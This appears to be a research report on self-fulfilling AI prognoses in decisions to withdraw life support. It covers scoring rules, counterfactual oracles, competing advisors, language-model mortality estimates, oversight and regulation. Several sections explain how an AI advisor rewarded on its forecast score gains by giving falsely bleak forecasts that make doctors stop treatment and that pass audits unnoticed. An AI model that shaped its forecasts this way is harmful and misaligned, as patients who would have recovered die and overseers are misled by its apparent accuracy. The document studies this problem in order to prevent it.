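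Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of recovery if treatment continues. If the advisor forecasts 20%, the doctors continue. The Brier score is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the patient recovers and 0.2² = 0.04 if not, so the expected score is

0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

If the advisor forecasts a 1% chance of recovery, the doctors stop treatment, the patient dies and the score is 0.01² = 0.0001. Lower is better, so the false forecast scores much better than an accurate one. Among 100 such patients, it also leads to the deaths of 20 who would have recovered.

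Replacing the Brier score with another standard measure would not help. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that all strictly proper rules give better expected scores when the outcome is more certain, and death after withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment (WLST) is nearly certain.

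A false forecast of 0% can score better than an honest one even if doctors do not always act on it. Let w be the probability that they stop treatment after this forecast, and p the patient's chance of recovery with treatment. The false forecast's expected score is (1 − w) × p and the honest forecast's is p × (1 − p), where lower is better. The false forecast therefore does better whenever w is greater than p. For a patient with a 20% chance of recovery, this happens if doctors stop treatment after the false forecast more than one time in five.

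Weaker influence also distorts forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that under any strictly proper rule, the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate in some situations where an accurate one exists. Suppose each percentage point the advisor takes off its 20% forecast lowers the real chance of recovery by only 0.2 points, perhaps because staff try a little less hard. The best-scoring forecast is then 10%. The real chance falls to 18%, so the forecast is 8 points too low, but its expected score is 0.154, which is better than the 0.16 for forecasting 20%.

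### Which training methods create the incentive

An incentive, in this sense, exists if training or selection favours forecasts because of what happens after people read them, even if the advisor doesn't want anything.

Training once on a fixed dataset creates no such incentive, because the patients in the records have already lived or died and the model's predictions during training can't change that. The model can still reproduce the effects of doctors' past pessimism. If earlier patients had a 20% chance of surviving with treatment, but doctors stopped treating a random half of them and that half died, the model will forecast a 10% chance of survival for similar patients.

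Retraining on later outcomes can make this worse, as the intensive care simulations showed, but it differs from rewarding the advisor for its score. Suppose 20% of patients recover if doctors continue treatment and none recover if they stop. If doctors continue after a forecast of 20% and stop after a forecast of 0%, both forecasts come true, and Oesterheld and colleagues call such forecasts fixed points. Under ordinary retraining, a model that starts at 20% stays there, because 20% of its patients recover. If developers instead reward the model for its score and let it try different forecasts, it will move to 0%, because a correct forecast of 0% scores better than a correct forecast of 20%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under a proper scoring rule, the fixed point with the best expected score is always an extreme one.

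Hudson lists other ways the incentive could arise. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A model that learned only from historical data might behave differently once it is in use and can influence outcomes. Competition between products could also select for harmful forecasts, which seems the most realistic risk for a hospital. If a hospital tries two advisors and keeps the one with the lower Brier score, it will choose the one that forecasts 1% over the one that forecasts 20%, even if neither developer intended this.

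*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to keep all consequences of deployed predictions out of training. The system would learn only from a fixed dataset, which would store most written sources as claims that someone made, not as facts. A neurologist's note that a patient had no hope of recovery would then be evidence about the neurologist's opinion as well as about the patient. This could help with indeterminate labels, but the paper only sets out requirements for this data-processing step and does not build it.

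The drawback is that the system loses a way to correct its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues' definition of honesty allows for mistakes caused by poor data or wrong starting assumptions, and their safety argument does not cover harm from such mistakes. An advisor that reports the 10% figure because its records are biased would therefore still count as honest.

### Grading only the forecasts that nobody reads

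Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggested a different solution for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and grades the answer against it. The rest of the time people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. Its reward is

R = I × S

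where S is a proper score and I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if people saw it. Manipulating readers can't increase the reward, because there are no readers whenever the reward counts. The best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody sees the forecast. They called this design a counterfactual oracle.

In the test, the oracle forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The oracle's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones, as intended.

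For life support, the problem is that doctors may stop treatment even without seeing a forecast. Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% chance of recovering if treatment continues, and doctors who have not seen the advisor's forecast stop treatment for 70 of them. Only 6 of the 100 recover, so the advisor learns to forecast 6%. It has no reason to manipulate anyone, and its forecast is correct for usual care, but the family needed to know the 20% chance with continued treatment. If doctors see the 6% forecast and stop treatment more often, the forecast also does harm.

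Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge this limit, writing that asking whether a medical treatment will work produces useful information only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. Here, that would mean continuing life support for every patient whose forecast the system hid. The hospital would then be randomly assigning patients to continued treatment, which raises ethical objections. It could instead grade hidden forecasts only for patients whose treatment continued anyway, and weight those patients, but this would require the same assumptions as any other weighted analysis.

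The system also learns slowly, because if it hides 5% of forecasts, 1,000 patients provide only 50 graded ones. A later version in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids this by hiding answers only in the AI's internal planning model. The forecast then depends on how well that model represents a world without the forecast. In that world, too, doctors often stop treating these patients.

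Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects on more basic grounds that a forecast that assumes nobody has read it no longer describes the real situation once people have. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities that remains correct however people act on it. A fixed mathematical rule determines the set, so the oracle has no choice to make. One version includes every self-fulfilling forecast, which in the coma example would mean both 0% and 20%. Reporting both is more honest than choosing one, but a family could not tell from the set alone that 20% applies if treatment continues and 0% if it stops.

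### A separate forecast for each decision

The advisor could state this directly: "20% if treatment continues, 0% if it stops." *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that such forecasts have a definite right answer if they affect the outcome only through the decision. That condition could fail if a bleak forecast also led staff to treat a patient less actively while life support continued.

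Even if a question has a right answer, the advisor may not give it, because the hospital can grade only the forecast for the decision it took. Suppose the advisor forecasts a 1% chance of survival if treatment continues and 0% if it stops. The doctors stop treatment and the patient dies. The 0% forecast gets a perfect score, and nobody ever tests the 1%. This is the same hidden false positive as in coma research, except that the grading now rewards it.

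Boeken and colleagues prove that, in general, no ordinary scoring rule solves this problem. They describe several workarounds, but each requires a condition that is hard to meet in intensive care.

One is to remove the part of the score that comes from unavoidable uncertainty. For a forecast f and a true probability p, the expected Brier score is

(p − f)² + p × (1 − p)

The honest forecast's score of 0.16 comes entirely from the second part. If the hospital estimates that part from groups of similar patients and subtracts it, the honest forecast scores zero on average and the advisor gains nothing by making outcomes more certain. But the false report also scores zero, because its forecast of death after stopping was correct, so the method does not penalize harmful advice.

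Earlier work by Chen and colleagues offers another option, which is to weight each score by the inverse of the decision's probability. Suppose doctors continue treatment for a random 5% of patients whatever the advisor forecasts. The false forecast of 1% can then be checked against these patients' outcomes, and each of their scores counts 20 times. The false report's expected score is 0.196, worse than the honest report's 0.16. The method works only if the hospital is willing to continue treatment at random, and with so few of these patients the scores would vary widely.

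The hospital could also reward the advisor mainly for the patient's outcome, with a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose recovery is worth 1 point, death is worth 0, and the accuracy bonus is at most 0.1. The honest report earns an average of 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.284, while the false one earns 0.1. The honest report scores higher, but someone has to assign a value to survival with severe disability, and patients disagree about that value. Honesty is also guaranteed to score higher only if there is a known minimum difference in value between the options, and in the hardest decisions the difference may be close to zero.

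### Changing the rule or adding a competitor

For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes. The rules work only if there is a limit on how much a slight change in the forecast can change the outcome's probability. They also penalize errors at some probabilities much more than at others. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome's probability by at most one point, tightening the permitted error from 0.05 to 0.01 on their scale raises the ratio between the penalties near two-thirds and near one-half from about 11 to about 130,000. An advisor trained this way might make large errors for patients whose probabilities fall where the penalties are small.

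Life-support decisions probably exceed the required limit anyway. If doctors continue treatment at a survival forecast of 2% and stop at 1%, a one-point change in the forecast can move a patient's real chance of survival from 20% to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule gives such close accuracy with three or more outcomes, and families usually care about at least death, severe disability and good recovery.

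*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs simple scoring rules that discourage manipulation in a model that includes audits. An equivalent audit after withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment would have to establish what continued treatment would have achieved, which is the missing information.

Hudson's solution is to use two advisors and score each by how much it beats the other. Suppose both report a 1% chance of survival with continued treatment, when the true chance is 20%. The doctors stop treatment, the patient dies as both predicted, and each advisor scores zero. Now suppose one advisor reports 20% instead. If the doctors act on the more hopeful forecast, treatment continues, and the honest advisor's expected Brier score is 0.160 against 0.196 for the other, so it gains 0.036 by telling the truth. An advisor gains nothing by making the patient's outcome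 more certain, because that helps both advisors equally.

In Hudson's experiments, which had eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without this competition became more accurate about the actions people chose but less accurate across all actions combined. Users' results stopped improving early. With competition, accuracy and users' results kept rising, and models unlearned manipulation they had already learned. But the environments were artificial, and the main proofs assume that both advisors know the true probabilities. Two advisors trained on the same hospital's records might both have the 1% as their best estimate, and then neither would challenge it.

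### Who answers for a forecast that came true

*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) argues that self-fulfilling prophecies produce "errors without error signals". In a hypothetical example, police captains use crime-prediction software with a fault that makes its predictions random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted hotspots. The officers record more crime there, so the predictions look accurate. Another captain rotates officers through the hotspots without adding patrols, sees that crime does not match the predictions, and starts looking for the fault.

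A faulty medical advisor could escape notice in the same way. If it gave random patients a 1% chance of survival and doctors stopped treatment every time, an audit comparing its forecasts with deaths would show almost perfect accuracy. King and Mertens call this specious quality assurance. The auditors may be diligent, and they may have no other way to check the forecasts.

Holding anyone responsible is also difficult. The developer can say that the software only made a prediction, and the doctor can say that the decision was based on the expected outcome. King and Mertens think this is most likely when the people who make predictions work separately from those who use them, and neither group realizes that the prediction affects the outcome.

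In their coma example, by contrast, everyone involved knows that a poor prognosis may lead doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, so someone can explain why treatment stopped. But the death does not prompt anyone to ask whether the prognosis was right, and after many such deaths doctors may trust the test more. King and Mertens distinguish this growing trust from a loop in which the deaths also enter the next model's training data. A hospital that never retrains its advisor avoids the loop, but its doctors' trust may still grow.

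They see no quick fix and recommend criticism and greater awareness of the problem. They write that controlled studies in which some decisions do not use the predictions could sometimes reveal self-fulfilling prophecies, but that people often need predictions before such studies are feasible. They make a philosophical argument and do not estimate how often self-fulfilling prophecies occur.

### Language models and deaths in intensive care

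Language models can estimate a patient's chance of death from their notes, and researchers have begun to test how well they do it. *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 preprint on groups of language models that reviewed and revised their own risk estimates. The researchers compared these groups with a simpler fixed-voting system on two sets of 1,607 intensive care records.

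| | eICU records | ICU-2012 records |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the models revised their estimate | 84.3% | 56.4% |
| Change in average risk score (scale of 0 to 1) | +0.081 | +0.054 |
| Change in acknowledging counterevidence | −21.6 points | −7.5 points |
| Running time compared with fixed voting | 1.97 times | 1.52 times |

Of the 761 revisions that moved a patient across the threshold between predicted survival and predicted death, 757 changed the prediction from survival to death. The models' ability to rank patients by risk did not clearly improve.

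The direction of the change is clear, but these figures do not establish the "overestimate" in the title. Higher scores are too high only if they exceed the death rate among similar patients, and Yesil gives no such comparison. The summary also does not include a comparison with doctors or report how the researchers counted deaths after WLST.

The scores rose when the models revised their estimates, so the revision procedure explains this pessimism more directly than doctors' past decisions to stop treatment do. Models that collect supporting evidence and overlook counterevidence could become more pessimistic even if every death in their training data had followed full treatment, so the pessimism does not prove that the models had absorbed those decisions.

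Researchers can just as easily miss a bias that a model has inherited. The "database model" for the hundred comatose patients had inherited the bias, but it would not have looked pessimistic because it matched the hospital's records exactly. To detect the bias, researchers would need patients whose treatment continued. They could then check whether the model underestimated recovery most for the kinds of patients from whom doctors usually withdraw treatment.

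*Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit* compares language models with APACHE II, an established severity score based on a fixed set of measurements. It found the models promising when they also had discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays, but concluded that their calibration and reliability needed to improve before clinical use. The comparison with APACHE II is useful, but it doesn't show how the models compare with a doctor at the bedside. Better calibration to hospital deaths would not settle the WLST question either.

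Tests of diagnosis avoid most of these problems. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported that its system MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. Each case had a known diagnosis that the system's answer could not change, so the researchers could tell when the system was wrong. A prognosis can't be checked this way for patients who died after life-sustaining treatment was withdrawn, because no one knows whether they would have survived if it had continued.

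## Checks on prognostic AI before and during use

Most hospitals would rely on doctors to catch an AI advisor's mistakes. The EU's AI Act takes the same approach. Under the Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override it and must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions too much. This is a reasonable safeguard against many errors, such as a drug dose ten times too high, which a doctor can recognize without help.

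An overly bleak prognosis is harder to recognize. Doctors base their expectations on earlier patients, many of whom died after withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST), and a model built from the same hospital's records is trained on the same deaths. If the model gives a patient a 2% chance of recovery and the doctor has never seen such a patient recover, the doctor will probably agree, and the family will hear two estimates based on the same evidence.

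When doctors follow advice to stop treatment, they also lose the chance to see whether the patient would have recovered. Suppose an advisor recommends stopping treatment for 100 patients, each of whom has a 20% chance of recovery if treatment continues. Doctors follow the advice for 90 patients, who all die, and override it for 10, of whom two recover. In the hospital's records, the advice appears right for 98 of the 100 patients, and the overrides appear wrong for eight of the 10. Doctors who saw these figures would probably override the advisor less often, although about 18 of the 90 would have recovered with continued treatment.

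Researchers often judge human oversight by "appropriate reliance", which is how well people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that the usual measures don't work here because nobody knows whether the advice was correct.

### How much forecasts change doctors' decisions

Zahuranec and colleagues tested whether a prognostic score changes doctors' treatment recommendations in *Variability in physician prognosis and recommendations after intracerebral hemorrhage* (2016). They sent written cases of brain haemorrhage to neurologists and neurosurgeons, 742 of whom took part, and randomly included a score in some versions. When the score gave no chance of independence, the odds that a doctor would recommend limiting treatment were 61% higher than for the same case without a score. When it gave a 66% chance, the odds were 54% lower.

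The doctors needed some help, since their estimates of the risk of death in a single case ranged from 0% to 100%. A shared score could make decisions about continuing treatment less arbitrary. But if the score is too pessimistic, the same error is repeated everywhere, and fewer patients will happen to have a doctor who continues treatment, leaving fewer outcomes that could reveal the error.

A biased model can lower clinicians' accuracy more than a standard model raises it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose the cause of breathing failure in written cases. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Showing clinicians what had influenced the biased model helped little, as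 accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The experiment could measure this harm because the diagnoses had known answers. The same reliance on a biased prognosis would be much harder to detect.

Forecasts may affect the care of real patients less than studies using written cases suggest. The American SUPPORT trial (1995) gave doctors computer estimates of survival for seriously ill patients and had nurses talk to the families about their wishes. Among 4,804 patients, this package did not change the timing of do-not-resuscitate orders or the days patients spent in intensive care, in a coma or on a ventilator before death. By contrast, the cancer prompts tested by Manz and colleagues, which asked doctors for one specific action, roughly quadrupled the rate of serious illness conversations. A forecast's influence therefore seems to depend on how the hospital presents it and what the hospital asks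 doctors to do, so a hospital cannot assume that its doctors will ignore bad forecasts or use good ones.

### What a hospital can check

None of the following checks is enough alone.

| Check | Failure it can catch | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record the time of and reason for each treatment limitation | Deaths after WLST that look like deaths despite full treatment | Reasons nobody wrote down |
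| State how the developers labelled those deaths | A hidden assumption that every withdrawal was right | A clearly stated label that is wrong |
| Report known and indeterminate outcomes separately | Good accuracy that comes from predicting withdrawals | Wrong forecasts for patients with indeterminate outcomes |
| Compare forecasts across defensible labels | A prognosis that depends on data preparation | An error common to all the labels |
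| Predict WLST separately from recovery | Forecasts based on very few patients whose treatment continued | Unrecorded signs that influenced doctors |
| Let the model abstain | False precision about uncertain patients | Errors the model makes with confidence |
| Monitor treatment rates and patient outcomes | Advice that leads to more withdrawals and deaths | Pessimism that was there before the model |

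Records of treatment limitations should include the reason for each decision and whether the doctor had seen the model's forecast. Doctors may stop treatment because of a neurological prognosis, failing organs or the patient's earlier instructions, and a mistaken neurological prognosis matters most in the first case. Even with these details, "family's wishes" may be recorded as the reason for a decision the family made after hearing a bleak prognosis.

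Databases should also record withheld treatments. The 2023 *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* notes that doctors in places that restrict withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment, including parts of East Asia, relatively often withhold new treatment, such as resuscitation if the heart stops again. A database that records only withdrawal would count these patients as fully treated.

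A hospital told that a model has an AUC of 0.92 should ask which patients were in the test group. If the group includes patients who died after withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment, part of the score may reflect skill at predicting doctors' decisions. If it excludes them, the score doesn't measure accuracy for the patients for whom the hospital most needs a forecast. Developers can report how many patients had known and indeterminate outcomes, how they labelled the indeterminate ones, and how accurate the model was for the known ones.

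Checks can show how much the forecasts for the indeterminate group change with the outcome label. For example, the forecasts of ten models trained by Schoeffer and colleagues differed widely for many patients whose life-sustaining therapy was withdrawn (WLST). They differed less for patients with known outcomes, so the ordinary instability of machine learning does not explain all of the variation.

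A doctor could therefore see "1% to 12%, depending on how we count earlier withdrawals" instead of a single number. But someone has to decide which labels are defensible, and a developer could leave out labels that produce extreme estimates to narrow the range. Choosing the labels before training the models would make this harder. The true chance may also lie outside the range, which is not a confidence interval.

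### Showing how much evidence lies behind a forecast

Predictions of WLST are easier to check than predictions of recovery, because hospitals can observe every decision to withdraw treatment. Schoeffer and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a patient's outcome would be known, which meant predicting whether doctors would continue treatment. The model had an AUC of 0.82.

Such a model can show that two identical forecasts rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose two patients each have a 2% forecast of recovery. Among 250 earlier patients like the first, doctors continued treatment for 200, and four recovered. The true recovery rate is probably between 0.5% and 5%. Among 250 earlier patients like the second, doctors continued treatment for only two, and neither recovered. That result is compatible with a recovery rate as high as 84%, so the second patient's forecast comes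 almost entirely from extrapolation.

One risk of displaying the withdrawal rate is that a doctor who reads that colleagues stopped treatment for 248 of 250 similar patients may take it as a recommendation to do the same. The wording "We know the outcome under continued treatment for only two similar patients" gives the same information with less pressure to conform.

The model could also abstain when the evidence is this thin. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest passing a case to a human or seeking a second opinion when experts have disagreed about similar patients, or when arbitrary design choices change the forecast. How often the model abstains depends heavily on the rule. Abstaining whenever the ten models' forecasts ranged from 1% or less to more than 10% would affect about 20% of the WLST patients. Abstaining whenever the expert panel disagreed about the 1% threshold would affect almost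 half of the panel's cases.

A model's abstention protects patients only if the hospital has decided what to do next. It could do harm if doctors treat the lack of a forecast as bad news. The *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* suggests observing patients with an indeterminate prognosis for longer, if this fits their goals. It cites a study from Taiwan, where withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment is restricted, in which 7% of cardiac arrest survivors woke more than a week after the arrest. Of those who woke this late, 74% had an excellent outcome at six months.

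Some developers may prefer not to predict recovery. If they predict expert opinion instead, as Schoeffer and colleagues suggest, they need to say so clearly, or doctors may gradually come to base decisions on the answer to a different question from the one they meant to ask. Another possible target is an early sign, such as the EEG result on day three. Hospitals could check this forecast for every patient still under treatment that day. But half of the neurological withdrawals in the Pittsburgh registry happened within 76 hours of the arrest, so even a three-day target would miss some patients, and it would not predict recovery, which is what the family wants to know about.

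### Monitoring treatment as well as accuracy

A model's accuracy can improve while patients do worse, as in the radiotherapy example. Suppose a hospital treats 200 comatose patients a year. The model gives a bleak forecast to 100 of them, who each have a 20% chance of recovery if treatment continues, and a better forecast to the other 100, who each have a 60% chance. At first doctors don't see the forecasts, and they stop treatment for 30 patients in the first group and 10 in the second. Once they see the forecasts, they stop treatment for 80 in the first group and still 10 in the second. For simplicity, suppose that doctors choose these patients at random within each group and that every patient whose treatment stops dies.

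| | Forecasts hidden | Forecasts shown |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Recorded false-positive rate | 21% | 7% |
| Patients whose treatment stopped | 40 | 90 |
| Patients who recovered | 68 | 58 |

Both accuracy measures improve while ten more patients die who would have recovered. A hospital that also tracked treatment would see withdrawals more than double.

The change in treatment also gives an earlier warning than the change in recovery. With 200 patients in each period, a fall from 68 recoveries to 58 could easily happen by chance, while a rise from 40 treatment withdrawals to 90 almost certainly would not. Such a rise is a reason to review the cases and compare them with similar patients elsewhere whose treatment continued. It does not prove harm, because doctors might be sparing patients treatment that could not help them.

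Monitoring cannot reveal errors that predate the model. In the example, doctors were already stopping treatment for 12 patients a year who would have recovered, and the hospital's baseline year would include those errors.

### How the 2023 guideline graded studies

Reviewers have to judge studies whose data they cannot correct. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* graded each study by its risk of bias from self-fulfilling prophecies. It rated the risk as moderate even if the test results were hidden from doctors or doctors delayed withdrawing life-sustaining treatment. It gave a lower rating only to studies from countries with legal or cultural limits on withdrawal, and raised that rating to moderate if the outcome was death and nothing prevented doctors from withholding new treatment.

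The panel judged the evidence on predicting death to be so compromised that it based its main recommendations on patients' function after at least three months. This does not fully solve the problem, because studies of function usually count both death and severe disability as a "poor outcome". A prediction of poor outcome is therefore still counted as correct when the patient dies after WLST.

The panel rated a single test as reliable only if most studies found a false-positive rate of 3% or less, with a confidence interval reaching no higher than 10%. Undetected false positives make that standard easier to meet. The separate grade for bias counteracts this, but a test could lose one grade for risk of bias and still count as reliable.

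Prediction models had to meet a different standard, an AUC above 0.8 and no sign of poor calibration in external validation. A model can meet both criteria by predicting doctors' decisions well. The panel recommended none of the three models it considered. It found too little evidence for two and advised against relying on the third alone. Even when a model is moderately reliable, doctors should tell families that the figure is "an objective estimate only, subject to considerable uncertainty".

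The panel's approach is still useful for AI, because a reviewer can apply its bias grades separately to a model's training data and test data. A model trained on ordinary hospital records but tested in Korea would have a high risk of bias in training and a lower risk in testing. The test could then show how much the training data had distorted the model's predictions.

### What current rules require

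Two documents guide research on clinical prediction models. Researchers following TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for reporting a study, should describe any treatments patients received and how they handled those treatments in developing or testing the model, if relevant. A researcher who thinks of treatment as drugs and operations could leave out withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment (WLST), though a careful one would include it.

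PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers judge a study's quality and risk of bias. It has 16 questions about developing a model and 18 about testing one, covering the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. The original PROBAST included a question on whether researchers determined the outcome without knowing the predictors, since that knowledge could influence an assessor's judgment. A death after WLST could easily pass this check even if the predictors were the reason treatment stopped, because whether the patient died needs no interpretation.

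*The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to rate the written output of systems such as language models. A panel of 58 people from 12 countries and regions reviewed the framework, and 42 of them voted on it. Its 21 items include accuracy, openness about uncertainty, avoidance of bias and attention to the patient's values. None of them covers how the developers labelled deaths after treatment limitation.

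That gap matters because the framework defines accuracy as consistency with established clinical evidence. If the evidence is too pessimistic, an equally pessimistic forecast will score well. Yeh and colleagues report good agreement among eight clinicians who scored AI-written reports, and even closer agreement between the clinicians and an automated scorer, but raters can agree because they share a mistake. The researchers have not yet linked the scores to patients' outcomes and call this an important next step.

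In the United States, some software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four legal conditions for the exemption. Software that analyses medical images or signals does not qualify, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. A model that analyses EEGs or brain scans is therefore a device, while one that uses only age, examination findings and laboratory results might be exempt.

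An exempt tool must also let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations. CITI Program, a training organisation, lists the information the FDA expects, including the data the developer used, how well those data represent the intended patients, the tool's performance in validation and its known limitations. How the developer handled WLST deaths could appear under limitations, but only if the developer recognises it as one. CITI Program adds that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device, so an advisor built for families would be one.

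The FDA used to treat most software for time-critical decisions as a device automatically. The National Law Review reports that the agency has removed most of the language to that effect and now considers urgency together with the level of automation when it judges whether doctors can review the software's advice. Urgency is a poor guide to the danger here, because a decision about life support on day five may leave hours for discussion and still be irreversible.

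The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem. Providers of high-risk systems must look for biases likely to affect health and safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk of feedback loops. These duties would cover a model retrained on deaths that followed its own forecasts. It is less clear that they cover a model trained once on deaths that followed doctors' forecasts, although this training also introduces a bias that affects health. Providers could even more easily overlook doctors' growing trust in a model that never changes.

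The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that AI-enabled medical devices remain under the Act's high-risk rules after this year's amendments. But the rules do not apply to them yet, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed parts of the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in separately listed fields, such as employment and education.

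The standards that would turn these duties into specific tests are mostly unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The status of medical devices under the Act could also change again. In September 2026 the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a pending reform of medical device law could remove them from the Act.

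### Randomised trials as a condition of use

None of these rules specifically requires a randomised trial before a hospital uses a model in decisions about life support. A trial would be useful because it can measure the model's effect without anyone having to know what would have happened to a particular patient. In such a trial, some hospitals show doctors the forecasts and others do not, and researchers compare all patients in both groups, including those who died after WLST. If the forecasts cause avoidable deaths, fewer patients will recover in the hospitals that show them, however accurate the model appears.

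Cost is a serious objection to a randomised trial. If 30% of patients recover without the model, researchers would need about 7,100 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 27% with it, and more if they randomised whole hospitals. The Pittsburgh registry included 2,391 patients over about 12 years, so a single hospital of that size would need more than 30 years to enrol enough patients. The trial would have to involve dozens of hospitals. Developers who hope to sell a model to hundreds of hospitals could reasonably share the cost.

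Randomising access to the forecasts raises a weaker ethical objection than randomising treatment. Nobody has to continue treatment against a family's wishes, and patients in the comparison group receive the care they would have had anyway. Withholding the forecasts would be hard to justify if doctors knew that the forecasts helped, but the trial is necessary because doctors do not know this. Comatose patients cannot consent, so hospitals would need to tell families about the trial and let them decline the use of a forecast.

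The hardest objection to answer about large trials is that developers may replace a model several times before one ends. One response is to test the whole policy for using the model, including who sees the forecast, when the model abstains and how long doctors must wait, and to allow updates under rules set in advance. Hospitals could also keep forecasts hidden in a small, randomly chosen share of units after the trial. This would provide a comparison group for each new version, although only large effects would be detectable with a small group.

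Before any trial, a hospital can run the model silently for several months, without showing its predictions to doctors. This is inexpensive and can reveal poor calibration to recorded outcomes, missing data or a mismatch with local patients. It does not test how doctors will respond to the predictions, which is the main danger in decisions about life support.

A trial can also miss harm. If doctors in both groups are too pessimistic, the trial will show no difference between the groups, and the shared error will remain. An overall result can also hide opposite effects, for example if the forecasts help save some patients with milder injuries but lead doctors to give up on those with severe injuries. Researchers should therefore report withdrawals and recoveries separately by predicted risk, and follow survivors long enough to record disability as well as survival.

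The checks a model needs should depend on how its forecasts will be used. A model used to remind doctors to ask about a patient's wishes can reasonably start with silent testing and close monitoring, because the patient can still choose more treatment. A model that may lead doctors to stop life support should need a randomised trial showing that patients do at least as well with it. The trial should set a rule in advance for hiding the forecasts again if withdrawals of life support rise without a good explanation.
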